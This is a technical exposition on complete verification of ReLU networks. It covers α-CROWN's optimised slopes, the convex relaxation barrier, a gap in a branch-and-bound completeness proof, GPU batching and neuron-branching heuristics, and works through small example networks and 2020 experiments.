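The verifier first needs bounds on s. The neuron with input x has l = −1 and u = 2, so CROWN's rule gives it slope 1. The neuron with input −x has l = −2 and u = 1, so it gets slope 0. With these slopes the lower bound on s is the minimum of 1·x + 0·(−x), which is −1. The upper lines add up to (x + 4)/3, so the upper bound on s is 2.

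Next, ReLU(s + 1) has an input between 0 and 3 and is active. ReLU(s), however, has an input between −1 and 2 and looks unstable. Its upper line is 2(s + 1)/3, which gives

f ≥ (s + 1) − 2(s + 1)/3 = (s + 1)/3.

The constraints of an LP with these hidden-layer bounds still imply s ≥ 0, because its first-layer triangles contain both lower sides. Its minimum is therefore 1/3, which is too low to prove f ≥ 0.5. The triangle for ReLU(s) is fixed before the LP is solved, using bounds that allow s to be negative.

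Bound propagation with the heuristic slopes does worse at first, with a bound of 0. But let the two slopes be α₁ and α₂, and use them both for the bound on s and for the bound on f. The lower bound on s is the minimum of (α₁ − α₂)·x. As long as α₁ ≥ α₂, this is −(α₁ − α₂), and carrying it through the remaining steps gives a bound on f of exactly

1 − (α₁ − α₂).

A gradient step of size 0.25 lowers α₁ and raises α₂ by 0.25 each:

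| Slopes (α₁, α₂) | Lower bound on s | Bound on f from these slopes | LP with these hidden-layer bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | −1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| (0.75, 0.25) | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

After one gradient step, the bound is tighter than the original LP bound and proves the property. After the second step, the slopes are equal and the lower bound on s is 0, so the verifier treats ReLU(s) as active. The second layer then needs no relaxation, and the bound equals the true value of 1.

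At the starting slopes, a third of the gradient comes from the lines used directly for f, and the rest comes through the lower bound on s. If the verifier held the bounds on s fixed and followed only the direct part, by duality it would end at the LP's value of 1/3.

An LP solver cannot adjust l and u in the same way. The triangle's upper side is g ≤ u(h − l)/(u − l), and if l and u were variables, this constraint would be nonlinear because it would contain products and quotients of variables. One could instead solve a separate LP for each hidden-layer bound. In this example, minimising s over the first-layer triangles gives 0, and the LP for f then gives 1. The advantage of α-CROWN is therefore speed, since solving LPs for every hidden-layer bound had already proved too slow inside branch and bound.

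Xu and colleagues plot the same effect over 200 iterations. With heuristic slopes, bound propagation gives a bound well below that of an LP that uses the hidden-layer bounds from those slopes. As the slopes improve, it quickly overtakes that LP. A new LP built from the optimised hidden-layer bounds is slightly tighter still, like the 0.6 in the middle row of the table. They add that most complete verifiers of the time built their LPs from similar or weaker unoptimised hidden-layer bounds, so the LP bound that α-CROWN overtakes in the plot is about as tight as those verifiers' LP bounds, or tighter.

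A plot of one bound doesn't establish how common this is, but Wang and colleagues provide some broader evidence in a comparison of LP verifiers on networks for digits and CIFAR-10 images. They ran the same LP with hidden-layer bounds from three sources: Wong and Kolter's method, CROWN, and jointly optimised slopes. CROWN's bounds gave much better results than Wong and Kolter's, and the jointly optimised ones improved the results further.

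### Where the tightening stops

Even with the best slopes for every bound, α-CROWN cannot give tighter bounds than an LP that also uses the best possible hidden-layer bounds. By duality, the slope-based bound in each layer is at most the LP's bound for the same triangles, and looser l and u in earlier layers can only enlarge the triangles. Salman and colleagues call this limit the convex relaxation barrier, and it applies to every method that relaxes each ReLU separately.

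They measured it in experiments that took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. Their strongest method, LP-ALL, solves LPs for the bounds of every hidden neuron and then for the output. They compared it with the greedy method, which uses Wong and Kolter's bounds throughout, and with an exact solver limited to one hour.

One network, a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, had been trained to resist attacks. At ε = 0.1, the greedy method failed to prove robustness for 71.3% of test images, LP-ALL for 61.6% and the exact solver for 34.4%. So for at least 27% of the images, the network is provably robust, but no choice of slopes can prove it without splitting. The network was not robust for at least 16.3% of the images.

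The barrier matters less for some networks trained with verification in mind. When Salman and colleagues trained the same architecture with Wong and Kolter's relaxation in the training objective, again at ε = 0.1, the greedy method left 18.3% of images unproved, LP-ALL 17.2% and the exact solver 14.5%. Better slopes could gain about one percentage point at most here, since the greedy bounds were already close to exact. Gradient-based tightening can help more on networks trained without regard to verification, which are also the networks that most need splitting.

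In practice α-CROWN stays below this ceiling, partly because Xu and colleagues use one slope per neuron for all the hidden-layer bounds and for the bound on f. Each hidden-layer bound is a separate minimisation problem with its own best slopes. For example, two later neurons might have inputs ReLU(x) − 0.25x and ReLU(x) − 0.75x, where x runs from −1 to 1. Neither input is ever negative. A slope of 0.25 proves this for the first input, and a slope of 0.75 proves it for the second. A shared slope of 0.5 gives a lower bound of −0.25 for both, so both neurons appear unstable.

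Separate slopes for every bound would avoid this but require many more variables. For five hidden layers of 100 unstable neurons each, one slope per neuron means 500 variables, while separate slopes for the lower and upper bound of every hidden neuron would mean 200,000. As a compromise, Wang and colleagues had all neurons in a layer share the slopes used to bound them, which reduces the number for the hidden-layer bounds to 2,000 in this example.

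The bound is also not a concave function of the slopes, so gradient ascent may stop at a point that is not the overall maximum. Back-substitution multiplies the slopes of successive layers together. For f = ReLU(ReLU(x)) with x between −1 and 1, the bound is −α₁·α₂. Slopes of (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give 0, but their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), gives −0.25, where a concave function would give at least 0. Gradient ascent still finds the maximum easily in this example, but it is not guaranteed to in a large network, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. Missing the maximum makes the bound looser, but the bound remains sound.

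Joint optimisation is also slow to run in every sub-domain. Wang and colleagues found that recomputing all hidden-layer bounds after each split took too long on their test networks, so they optimise these bounds once, for the whole box, and afterwards update only the bound of the neuron just split. This leaves the triangles in each sub-domain looser than they could be, but it lets the verifier process many more sub-domains, which was a net benefit on most of their networks. Most of the advantage over a fixed-bound LP therefore comes from the optimisation at the root.

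Splitting a ReLU fixes its slope, so the verifier can no longer adjust it. If the verifier splits h₁ instead of h₂ in the small network, ReLU(h₁) is 0 where h₁ is negative, as if α were 0, and x where h₁ is non-negative, as if α were 1. The formula −|α − 0.25| − 0.25 then gives −0.5 and −1, both worse than the −0.25 before the split. The LP bound stays at −0.25 on both sides because the LP keeps the split constraints. Bound propagation ignores them and no longer has a slope it can adjust to compensate. The verifier can still use the old bound of −0.25, which remains valid on both sides, but the split doesn't improve it.

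At a leaf, no α is left to optimise, so the bound is the minimum of one fixed linear function over the whole box. Further gradient steps cannot change this bound, even if it is negative.

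## Why splitting every neuron was not enough

A search that bounds its sub-domains with linear programs (LPs) can keep splitting until no relaxation remains, which makes the last LP in each branch exact. By contrast, Xu and colleagues proved that a search using only bound propagation can split every unstable neuron and still leave the property undecided. They therefore kept the LP for sub-domains that bound propagation cannot resolve. Their proof that this is enough to decide the property has a gap, although their algorithm avoids it.

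### A network that always outputs zero

Theorem 3.1 in their paper is a single sentence: branch and bound is incomplete when bound propagation is the bounding method. The proof is a counterexample. Let x range from −1 to 1, and give two hidden neurons the same input:

h₁ = h₂ = x, f(x) = ReLU(h₁) − ReLU(h₂).

The two terms cancel, so f is 0 for every x and the property f(x) ≥ 0 holds. Both neurons are unstable, and splitting both produces four leaves:

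| Sign of h₁ | Sign of h₂ | Inputs | f on the leaf | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| non-negative | non-negative | 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 | x − x = 0 | 0 |
| negative | negative | −1 ≤ x < 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
| negative | non-negative | none | 0 − x | −1 |
| non-negative | negative | none | x − 0 | −1 |

The leaves with opposite signs are empty because no x is both negative and non-negative. Bound propagation still gives each of them a bound of −1, the smallest of the four bounds. The verifier has no neuron left to split, so it stops without an answer.

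The splits have even made the bound worse. Before any split, a slope of ½ for h₁ gives f ≥ ½x − ½(x + 1) = −½, which is also the LP's bound. After the splits, the bound falls to −1 unless the verifier keeps the better of the old and new bounds.

### Where the bound goes wrong

Splitting every neuron was not enough because bound propagation drops the split constraints, as described in the first section. It uses the right function on each leaf, but minimises it over the whole input box rather than only the part where that leaf's split constraints hold.

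In the leaf where h₁ is negative and h₂ is non-negative, f becomes −x, and its minimum over the box is at x = 1. At that point h₁ is 1, which violates the first split constraint. The two constraints together exclude every point in the box, but the calculation doesn't use either of them.

Later verifiers fixed this limitation by giving each split constraint a multiplier, or by shrinking the input box to fit the constraints. Plain bound propagation still has it, as Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett note in *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on verifying networks that control physical systems such as aircraft.

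This error may stop the verifier from proving a true property, but it never lets the verifier prove a false one. Minimising over a larger set can only lower the minimum, so the lower bound stays sound. On an empty sub-domain, every number is a sound lower bound because no input there could contradict it.

Disproofs need more care. Algorithm 1, the pseudocode in Xu and colleagues' paper, also computes an upper bound on f for each sub-domain and ends the search with a counterexample if one of these is negative. That is correct for a sub-domain that contains inputs, because f is then negative at all of them. For an empty sub-domain it can go wrong. Consider

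f(x) = ReLU(x + 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x) − 0.5

for x between −1 and 1. The true minimum is 0.5. The leaf where both neurons are negative requires x < −0.5 and x > 0.5, so it is empty. On that leaf f reduces to the constant −0.5, and the upper bound is −0.5 too. Followed literally, the pseudocode would announce a counterexample that does not exist.

This network never reaches such a leaf, since slopes of 1 prove f ≥ 0.5 before any split, but a larger network could. To guard against this, a verifier can run the network on an actual input before reporting a counterexample. Wang and colleagues suggest doing so at the input that minimises the lower bound and using the network's true output there as an upper bound. That input may lie outside the sub-domain, but it lies in the box, so a negative output there is a real violation.

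### The four leaves of the small network

The always-zero network could suggest that empty leaves are the whole problem. The small network from the first section, where f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), has a second difficulty. Splitting h₁ first proves neither side, as the previous section found, so the verifier then splits h₂ on both:

| Sign of h₁ | Sign of h₂ | f on the leaf | Bound propagation | True minimum on the leaf |
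|---|---|---|---|---|
| non-negative | non-negative | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| non-negative | negative | x | −1 | 0 |
| negative | non-negative | 0.5 − x | −0.5 | none (empty) |
| negative | negative | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two leaves remain undecided. One is empty because no x satisfies both x < 0 and x ≥ 0.5. Its bound of −0.5 comes from x = 1 and is as meaningless here as it was in the always-zero network.

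The leaf with h₁ non-negative and h₂ negative is different because it contains the inputs from 0 up to 0.5. On these inputs f equals x, so its true minimum is 0. Bound propagation uses the correct function but evaluates it at x = −1, outside the leaf, and gets a bound of −1. The leaf's constraints don't conflict, so a feasibility check cannot rule it out. The verifier also cannot correct the bound by splitting further, because every neuron is already split.

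### Which splits do the damage

Both failures depend on splitting h₁. In the small network, as the previous section showed, splitting h₂ first proves the property at once.

The same is true of the always-zero network. Where h₂ is non-negative, the bound is the minimum of (α − 1)·x, which is 0 for α = 1. Where h₂ is negative, the bound is the minimum of α·x, which is 0 for α = 0. BaBSR would choose to split h₂, which scores 0.5, while h₁ scores 0. So Xu and colleagues' verifier, which combines BaBSR with optimised slopes, would prove the property in their own counterexample. The proof of Theorem 3.1 considers a search that has split both neurons.

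Shifting the input is enough to bring the failure back. Write x as t − 5, with t between 4 and 6. The function has not changed, but both neurons now have a bias of −5, and BaBSR's score depends on the bias. With s = 0.5, the scores are

- for h₁: |min(2.5, −2.5)| = 2.5,
- for h₂: |min(−2.5, 2.5) + 0.5| = 2.

BaBSR now splits h₁, and the bound is −1 on both sides. The remaining split, on h₂, gives the four leaves in the first table, and the search is stuck. The theorem therefore also holds for this splitting rule and for optimised slopes, though showing this takes a slightly different network.

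The effect of a split on the bound depends on the sign of the ReLU's weight in f. If the weight is negative, as for h₂, a split replaces −ReLU(h) by −h or 0. Both are at least as large as −ReLU(h) everywhere in the box, so evaluating them at inputs outside the sub-domain cannot pull the bound below the true minimum of f. If the weight is positive, as for h₁, the split replaces ReLU(h) by h or 0, which are both at most ReLU(h). The replacement is too small at inputs on the wrong side of the split. In the small network, for example, replacing ReLU(x) by x at x = −1 gives a value that is too small by 1.

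For a network with one hidden layer, the verifier can therefore avoid the problem by splitting only neurons with negative weight and optimising the slopes of the others. Once it has split all the negative ones, only ReLUs with positive weight are still relaxed. The best slopes make up for that relaxation exactly, by the exchange of minimum and maximum in the previous section. The resulting bound is at least the true minimum of f over the box, so the verifier always proves a true property, without solving an LP.

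In deeper networks, a verifier cannot sort first-layer neurons into safe and unsafe ones in advance. The weight that reaches such a neuron depends on the slopes and splits in later layers, so it can be positive in one sub-domain and negative in another.

### The completeness theorem and its proof

Xu and colleagues address this by using linear programming to detect every infeasible leaf, which they prove makes branch and bound with bound propagation complete (Theorem 3.2).

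1. With N unstable neurons there are at most 2ᴺ leaves, and together they cover the box.
2. Some leaves contain inputs and some are empty. The empty ones contribute nothing, so the others cover the box by themselves.
3. Every ReLU is linear at a leaf. The input of each hidden neuron is therefore a linear function of x, and each split constraint is a linear constraint on x. An LP with these constraints has a solution exactly when the leaf contains an input.
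4. The verifier uses the LP to remove the empty leaves and takes the smallest bound among the rest.
5. On each remaining leaf the network is linear, so bound propagation gives the exact minimum of f there. The smallest of these minima is the minimum over the box.

The second step of the proof contains a harmless error, the claim that the neurons in the counterexample cannot have the same sign. They always have the same sign, and the conflict arises when the splits assign them opposite signs.

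Empty leaves can far outnumber the rest. Suppose a network has one input and one hidden layer of 20 neurons. Each neuron's input changes sign at one point at most, so these points divide the input range into at most 21 intervals. Therefore, at most 21 of the 1,048,576 sign combinations contain an input. A network with more inputs can have more nonempty leaves, but the example shows why the theorem mainly concerns empty ones.

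The gap is in the fifth step. The following check is this reference's own. f is linear on a leaf, but bound propagation minimises that linear function over the whole box, and the leaf is usually only part of the box. The small network is a counterexample. On the leaf with h₁ non-negative and h₂ negative, the exact minimum is 0, but bound propagation gives −1. Removing the empty leaf leaves bounds of 0.5, −1 and 0, so the property is still undecided and the search is incomplete, even though the condition in Theorem 3.2 is satisfied.

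The always-zero network doesn't show this, because f is the constant 0 on both of its non-empty leaves, and a constant has the same minimum over a leaf as over the box.

The theorem needs a stronger condition, which is that at every leaf bound propagation leaves undecided, the LP must minimise f subject to the split constraints instead of only testing whether they conflict. The first three steps of the proof then remain valid, and the fifth becomes true because the LP at a leaf uses no relaxation and omits no constraints. In the small network, minimising x subject to 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.5 gives 0, which decides the undecided non-empty leaf. On the empty leaf, the solver returns "infeasible".

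Algorithm 1 already works this way. Its fallback solves the LP to bound f, using hidden-layer bounds from optimised bound propagation. The verifier discards a sub-domain if the LP proves the property there or shows that the sub-domain is infeasible. The mistake is therefore in the theorem's explanation of why the LP is necessary, and the algorithm does more than the theorem requires.

Wang and colleagues nearly make the same point in an appendix comparing their method with this one. They say the earlier method essentially solves the relaxed problem without the split constraints, and may miss the global minimum even after splitting every unstable neuron. That description applies to non-empty leaves as well as empty ones. But they then describe the LP's task as checking for inconsistent splits, which is again the weaker condition of Theorem 3.2. The completeness proof for their own method correctly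 requires the bounding method to find the exact minimum on every leaf, with the split constraints included.

### Strict inequalities

The definition of a split has one strict inequality, h < 0. A linear program needs a region that includes its boundary, because otherwise there may be no point where the minimum is reached. Solvers therefore take constraints with ≤ or ≥, so a verifier has to replace h < 0 with h ≤ 0. Ehlers' constraints for an inactive neuron already had this form, and Akinwande and colleagues define the two halves of a split as h ≥ 0 and h ≤ 0.

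The change matters for the always-zero network. On the leaf where h₁ is negative and h₂ is non-negative, the solver receives x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0. The point x = 0 satisfies both, so the solver finds the leaf feasible, even though it is empty under the strict definition. A verifier that used the LP only to detect conflicts would keep this leaf and its bound of −1, and so would fail on the network that Xu and colleagues use to show why the LP is needed.

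Minimising f avoids the difficulty. The leaf has shrunk to the single point x = 0, where its function −x equals 0. The LP's minimum is therefore 0, so the property holds on the leaf and the verifier discards it.

This works for every network. Replacing < by ≤ adds only inputs at which some split neuron has h = 0. At such an input, ReLU(h) and both lines that a split can replace it with equal 0. The neuron's output is correct on either side of the split, so the inputs to the next layer are also correct, and the same argument applies there. The leaf's linear function therefore equals f at every input the solver allows.

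A negative LP minimum means the solver has found an input in the box at which the network violates the property, so the added inputs cannot make the minimum negative if the property holds. Neighbouring sub-domains now overlap where h = 0, which is harmless because a proof only requires the sub-domains to cover the box. Akinwande and colleagues rely more heavily on overlap being allowed. When their verifier splits a state of the controlled system between two points of a grid, it extends both pieces outward to grid points, so the pieces can overlap in a strip.

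### When the verifier calls the LP

Since LPs are slow, Xu and colleagues want to use them only when bound propagation is stuck. Their text gives two conditions for this:

- further splitting and bounding no longer improves the bounds, or
- the verifier has split every unstable neuron.

The pseudocode instead calls the LP when the number of undecided sub-domains exceeds a threshold η. Xu and colleagues set η to 12,000 in their experiments. In one place they say this is to avoid excessive splits, and in another they attribute it to limited GPU memory.

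Xu and colleagues' argument that the length test preserves completeness is invalid. They reason that a list that long means a deep search tree, so the sub-domains checked at that stage include more than the worst case in which every neuron has been split. But a network with N unstable neurons has at most 2ᴺ leaves. For N = 13 that is 8,192, so the list can never reach 12,000, and the search can split all 13 neurons without solving a single LP. The always-zero network has at most four leaves, so with the length test alone, the fallback would never run on the example they wrote to justify it.

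The test can also miss larger networks, because if each split leaves one side proved and the other undecided, the list holds a single sub-domain however deep the search goes. A shallow search can also produce a list of 12,000 sub-domains. If the verifier splits every sub-domain equally often, the list reaches that length after 14 splits along each branch, whereas the smallest of the three CIFAR-10 networks in the experiments has 3,172 ReLUs. Most unstable neurons would still be relaxed at that depth, and an LP there can leave a sub-domain undecided, just as bound propagation did.

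Completeness therefore depends on the second condition in the text, which the pseudocode omits. The length test and the test for stalled bounds can make a search faster, but only an LP at every undecided leaf guarantees an answer. According to Wang and colleagues, most runs finish or time out before splitting every unstable neuron, so they rarely reach the LP step.

On the small network, the rules in the text lead to the following search when h₁ is split first.

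1. Bound propagation with the best slope gives −0.25 for the whole box.
2. The split on h₁ gives −1 and −0.5. The bounds have stopped improving, so the verifier calls the LP, which gives −0.25 on both sides if the bounds on h₂ stay the same. Neither side is proved.
3. The split on h₂ gives 0.5, −1, −0.5 and 0. The verifier discards the leaves with 0.5 and 0.
4. No unstable neuron remains, so the verifier calls the LP on the other two leaves. One has a minimum of 0 and the other is infeasible, which proves the property.

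The search solved four LPs, and the two in the second step achieved nothing. A search that used LPs throughout would have solved seven: one for the whole box, two after the first split and four after the second.

The fallback is slow at the scale of the experiments. The verifier solves the LPs for the stored sub-domains one after another, or in parallel if it has several processor cores, but Xu and colleagues allowed only one core and one hour per property. In their comparison, the LP-based BaBSR verifier averaged 522.5 seconds and 585 branches on the easiest properties, or about 0.9 seconds per branch. At that rate, 12,000 sub-domains would take three hours, or an hour and a half if each branch stands for two LPs. A search that reached the threshold would therefore run out of time during its first round of LPs, unless the verifier could remove large parts of the list without solving every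 LP.

### Going back to the parent

Xu and colleagues use the LP to remove such parts. When the LP proves the property on a sub-domain or finds the sub-domain infeasible, the verifier applies the LP to the parent, the sub-domain that was split to produce it. If the LP gives either result for the parent too, the verifier deletes everything below the parent, including the other half of the split and all sub-domains later produced from that half.

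This helps because bound propagation often fails to detect a conflict when it first arises. Suppose the first two split constraints on a branch contradict each other, and the verifier then splits ten more neurons. The contradictory sub-domain now has up to 1,024 descendants, all empty. Bound propagation discards those whose bound happens to be non-negative and keeps the rest. Checking every descendant could take 1,024 LPs. If the verifier instead checked one descendant and moved up a level at a time, it would need only ten more LPs to reach the sub-domain where the conflict began, and could then delete the whole group. Xu and colleagues describe only the step from a sub-domain to its parent, so this saving assumes that the verifier repeats the step for as long as it succeeds.

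The step can also fail. In the small network, the leaf with h₁ negative and h₂ non-negative is infeasible in the LP. Its parent requires only that h₁ be negative and has an LP bound of −0.25, so the extra program removes nothing.

Above the leaves, an LP can also fail to detect a conflict between the split constraints on two neurons in deeper layers. The inputs to these neurons depend on earlier ReLUs, some of which the LP still relaxes to triangles, so it may find values that satisfy both constraints even though no real input does. The verifier then has to keep the parent and process its descendants separately.

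## Splitting many sub-domains at once on a GPU

The LP-based verifiers of 2017 to 2020 bounded one sub-domain at a time. Xu and colleagues take several hundred from the list at once, split each one and bound all the halves in a single pass on a GPU. On their benchmark, this batched search with optimised slopes was up to 44 times as fast as BaBSR with linear programs. When the batched search used fixed CROWN-style slopes instead, it was slightly slower than BaBSR.

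### Algorithm 1, line by line

The algorithm takes the network f, the region C, a batch size n and the threshold η for the LP fallback. It runs as follows.

1. Bound f over the whole of C with optimised slopes.
2. Put C on the list of undecided sub-domains, together with its bounds.
3. Repeat the remaining steps while the overall lower bound is negative and the overall upper bound is not.
4. Take n sub-domains off the list and choose an unstable neuron in each by its BaBSR score. If the list holds fewer than n, take them all.
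5. Split each sub-domain at its chosen neuron, which gives 2n new ones.
6. Bound all 2n together, again with optimised slopes.
7. Discard those with a lower bound of zero or more and put the others on the list.
8. Set the overall lower bound to the smallest lower bound on the list, and update the upper bound in the same way.
9. If the list is longer than η, call the LP solver.

With n = 1, this is the ordinary branch-and-bound loop. Each sub-domain in the batch has its own list of splits and its own next neuron to split, so the sub-domains can come from different parts of the search tree.

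### Why bound propagation fits in a batch

To bound a sub-domain, the verifier multiplies a row of coefficients by each layer's weights in turn. All sub-domains share these weights and differ only in their hidden-layer bounds, their slopes and which ReLUs the splits have fixed. These differences enter as separate factors between the matrix products. The verifier can therefore stack the coefficients of all 2n sub-domains into one matrix and multiply it by each layer's weights once, and GPUs are designed for such large products.

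The verifier also batches the gradient steps. It adds up the 2n bounds and differentiates the sum in one backward pass, which gives the gradients for the whole batch. Each sub-domain's slopes affect only its own bound, so the derivative of the sum with respect to those slopes equals the derivative of that bound.

An LP solver has no such fixed sequence of operations. The simplex method, for example, moves from one corner of the feasible region to the next, and each move depends on where the last one ended. The moves and the number of them differ between sub-domains, so a GPU cannot carry them out in lockstep.

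### What the batch size buys and costs

According to Xu and colleagues, a verifier that computes n bounds at once can either extend the tree below a single node by log₂ n levels or split n/2 nodes once each. In their pseudocode, however, the verifier picks n nodes and computes 2n bounds. With n = 400, it therefore bounds 800 sub-domains per round, not the 400 implied by the text.

The pseudocode also uses only the second option, since it splits each sub-domain once per round. The list starts with one entry and at most doubles each round, so it takes at least nine rounds to reach 400. A property that needs only a few dozen splits never fills the batch.

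Splitting one sub-domain through many levels would fill the batch at once, but it can waste most of the work. If a single split would prove both halves, going down eight levels produces 256 pieces where two were enough. Splitting one level at a time avoids this. When the property is true, the verifier must split every sub-domain that its bound leaves undecided, whether it processes them singly or in hundreds. Batching therefore changes the timing of the splits but not their total number, as long as the choice of neuron depends only on the sub-domain itself.

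There are two exceptions. If the property is false, a one-at-a-time search might reach a counterexample early and stop, while a batched search also bounds the other sub-domains in the round. If an LP later rules out a parent sub-domain, the verifier discards everything below it, including splits that a slower search would not yet have made.

Larger batches also need more memory, because every sub-domain in the batch has its own bounds, slopes and coefficients. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) measured this on a digit network with six layers of 256 neurons. Peak memory rose from 212 MB with a batch of 512 to 1,537 MB with a batch of 4,096, or about 0.37 MB for each additional sub-domain. The network's weights take up only 1.5 MB.

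### The 2020 experiments

Xu and colleagues tested three convolutional networks for CIFAR-10 images, all trained to resist attacks. Base has 3,172 ReLUs, Wide has twice as many filters and 6,244 ReLUs, and Deep has four convolutional layers instead of two. The batch size was 400 for Base and 200 for the others. Each property states that no allowed change to an image makes the network score one particular wrong class above the correct one. Every method ran on one processor core for up to an hour per property, and the methods that could use a GPU also ran on a GTX 1080 Ti, a consumer graphics card.

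The properties came from Lu and Kumar, who had sorted those for Base by how long BaBSR took to solve them. Easy properties took under 800 seconds, medium ones up to 2,400 and hard ones longer. BaBSR therefore solves all the easy and medium ones. The table gives average times, with the share of properties unsolved after an hour in brackets. The learned rule is the version of Lu and Kumar's graph network that keeps learning during the search.

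| Properties | BaBSR with LPs | Learned rule with LPs | Lagrangian decomposition | Batched bound propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, easy | 522 s (0%) | 207 s (0%) | 15.7 s (0%) | 11.9 s (0%) |
| Base, medium | 1,335 s (0%) | 638 s (0.4%) | 51.9 s (0.4%) | 42.0 s (0%) |
| Base, hard | 2,875 s (35.2%) | 1,255 s (15.6%) | 628 s (13.4%) | 634 s (13.0%) |
| Wide | 3,326 s (50.3%) | 1,642 s (19.0%) | 511 s (11.4%) | 375 s (8.5%) |
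| Deep | 2,855 s (54.0%) | 1,846 s (18.4%) | 230 s (4.4%) | 81.6 s (1.6%) |

MIPplanet did worse than all of these on most sets and left 16.5% of even the easy properties unsolved.

The new verifier is faster than BaBSR with LPs because it processes each sub-domain much more quickly, even though it searches a larger tree. On the easy set, it needed 2,589 branches on average, compared with 585 for BaBSR, but took less than 5 milliseconds per branch, compared with 0.9 seconds. The overall speedup of 44 times comes from being nearly 200 times as fast per branch while needing 4.4 times as many branches.

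The advantage over Lagrangian decomposition, the other method that computes bounds on a GPU, is much smaller. The two tie on the hard set, where timeouts probably make up most of both average times. If each timeout counts as 3,600 seconds, the unsolved 13% contribute about 470 seconds. The clearest difference is on Deep, where the new verifier was almost three times as fast and needed 1,439 branches instead of 6,721. Xu and colleagues don't explain why it needed fewer branches. Jointly optimised hidden-layer bounds are a plausible reason, since a deeper network has more layers whose bounds can improve.

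The GPU accounts for only part of the gain over BaBSR. On a single processor core without a GPU, Xu and colleagues' verifier was still much faster than BaBSR and competitive with the learned rule. More cores helped, but less than proportionally, and even eight cores were well behind the GPU, especially on Wide and Deep.

### Batching and tight bounds together

Xu and colleagues ran the verifier with each of the two components switched off to separate their effects. The table gives the average time and, in brackets, the speed relative to BaBSR with LPs.

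| Properties | Batches, fixed slopes | Optimised slopes, no batches | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, easy | 587 s (0.89×) | 94.1 s (5.6×) | 11.9 s (44×) |
| Base, medium | 1,470 s (0.91×) | 362 s (3.7×) | 42.0 s (32×) |
| Base, hard | 3,014 s (0.95×) | 1,384 s (2.1×) | 634 s (4.5×) |
| Wide | 3,457 s (0.96×) | 737 s (4.5×) | 375 s (8.9×) |
| Deep | 2,999 s (0.95×) | 287 s (9.9×) | 81.6 s (35×) |

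The easy and medium rows are the most informative, because in the others BaBSR hit the one-hour limit on a third to a half of the properties, which pushes the ratios towards 1.

Batching alone fails because loose bounds make the tree grow exponentially, while batching speeds up the search by at most a constant factor. Processing 400 sub-domains in the time of one would make up for fewer than nine extra splits on every branch.

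In the small network from the first section, f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), no batch size would be enough with CROWN's fixed slope of 1 for h₁. The side where h₂ is negative has a bound of −1, and splitting h₁ there as well leaves a leaf with the same bound. Splitting h₂ is enough if the slopes are optimised.

Optimised slopes help even without batches, but they leave much of the GPU idle. Each sub-domain needs up to ten gradient steps in sequence, and each step is a small calculation for hardware that can run hundreds of them in parallel. Adding batches to optimised slopes made the search 2 to 9 times as fast, far below the limit of n times that Xu and colleagues mention. Some shortfall is to be expected, because a GPU already spreads the work for a single sub-domain over many of its units and early rounds don't fill the batch.

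### Choosing the neuron

A faster bounding step does not make up for bad splits either. In the small network, splitting h₂ first settles the property with three bounds, one for the box and one for each half. Splitting h₁ first takes seven bounds, which batching computes in three passes, but two leaves still need the LP solver.

Xu and colleagues chose neurons with BaBSR, which estimates the effect of a split from a formula. Filtered smart branching (FSB), which De Palma and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses BaBSR scores to shortlist neurons, then tests each one by splitting it provisionally and bounding both halves, and keeps the best candidate. FSB is a form of strong branching that takes less computation, and it suits a GPU because the verifier can bound the trial halves of many candidates together.

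In the always-zero network with shifted input, BaBSR's score favours the wrong neuron. With optimised slopes, FSB would try both neurons, find that splitting the other one proves the property immediately, and choose that one.

Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, looked for a rule that approaches FSB's quality without the trial splits. When a bound is negative, the linear function behind it has its minimum at some corner x* of the input box. Unless x* is a real counterexample, the relaxation is too loose there, and the rule looks for the neuron responsible. With w again the weight on a neuron's ReLU in the bound, the score is

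|w| · (height of the upper line at x* − true ReLU output at x*) if w < 0, and 0 otherwise.

For example, two neurons with equal weights might have input ranges of [−2, 18] and [−4, 4]. BaBSR's formula uses the gap between each neuron's upper line and the ReLU at h = 0, where the gaps are almost the same, 1.8 and 2. But if x* gives the neurons inputs of 8 and 0, the gaps there are 1 and 2, so the neuron with the narrower range contributes twice as much to the error at the point where the proof fails.

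The rule ignores neurons with positive weight because gradient steps can still adjust their lower lines, whereas only a split or tighter hidden-layer bounds can move an upper line. Splitting positive-weight neurons also caused the trouble described in the previous section. When Li and colleagues also counted the gap at the lower line, the average number of branches on the Base network rose from 578 to 43,855 over the properties that both versions solved.

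They tested the rule in α,β-CROWN on an RTX 4090, a much faster card than the one used in 2020. The table gives average branches and times.

| Network | BaBSR | Counterexample-guided | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474 (40.7 s) | 48,757 (29.4 s) | 34,936 (26.1 s) |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533 (25.2 s) | 52,884 (30.9 s) | 19,768 (19.6 s) |
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699 (9.8 s) | 8 (7.1 s) | 6 (10.3 s) |
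| MNIST ConvBig | 911 (8.5 s) | 996 (9.6 s) | 651 (8.4 s) |

FSB needs the fewest branches on every network. It is the slowest only on Deep, where the trial splits take more time than they save. The counterexample-guided rule has worse averages than BaBSR on two of the four networks, although on Wide it needs no more branches than BaBSR for 83% of the properties. A few very hard properties dominate the averages, while the median number of branches is at most 52 in every case.

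The rule can also give every neuron a score of zero. In the small network, x* is one end of the input interval, so h₂ is at one end of its range, where the upper line meets the ReLU and the gap is zero. h₁ has positive weight, so it scores zero by definition. With thousands of inputs this should be rare, because the corner x* seldom puts a hidden neuron exactly at the end of its range.

*Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* instead spends more time on each choice. It splits each candidate, splits both halves again, and scores the candidate by the result two levels down, whereas FSB tests only one split ahead. If the two halves score S₁ and S₂, the lookahead adds a multiple of S₁S₂/(S₁ + S₂ + 1) to the candidate's immediate score, so a candidate that helps only one half gains little.

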